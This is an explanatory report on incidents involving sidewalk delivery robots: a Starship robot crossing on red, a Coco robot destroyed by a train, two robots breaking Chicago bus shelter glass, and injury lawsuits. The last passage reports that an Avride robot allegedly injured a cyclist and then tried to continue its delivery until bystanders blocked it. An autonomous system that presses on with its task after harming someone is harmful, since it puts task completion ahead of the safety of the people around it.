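Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, blamed a misread signal. In El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, he said the robot's light sensor was faulty, the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from where it stood, and darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system. This is the manufacturer's account, not an official finding. Starship says its robots had crossed that junction successfully more than 4,000 times, so ordinary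 use had not exposed the problem.

Aaviksoo also said that the absence of approaching vehicles may have influenced the robot's decision to cross. Other road users' behaviour may therefore have contributed to that decision, although nobody was trying to mislead the robot.

Stopping can be dangerous too. In January 2026, a Coco robot stopped on a railway line in Miami and was destroyed by a train, according to ZDNet Korea, which gave no cause. Two months later, a Serve robot and a Coco robot each broke the glass of a Chicago bus shelter, within a few days of each other. Both companies said nobody was hurt, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. Coco opened an internal investigation, and Serve said it was reviewing the incident.

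Two injury claims remain allegations. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a parking attendant in Tempe, Arizona, has sued Starship, alleging that one of its robots knocked her to the ground in 2023. In Jersey City, a cyclist says that an Avride robot cut in front of him in October 2025 and that he suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone. Avride has acknowledged an accident but declined to discuss details because of the legal proceedings, according to the Korean newspaper report *배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절* (이, 2026). The robot reportedly tried to continue its delivery, and bystanders blocked it with their legs.
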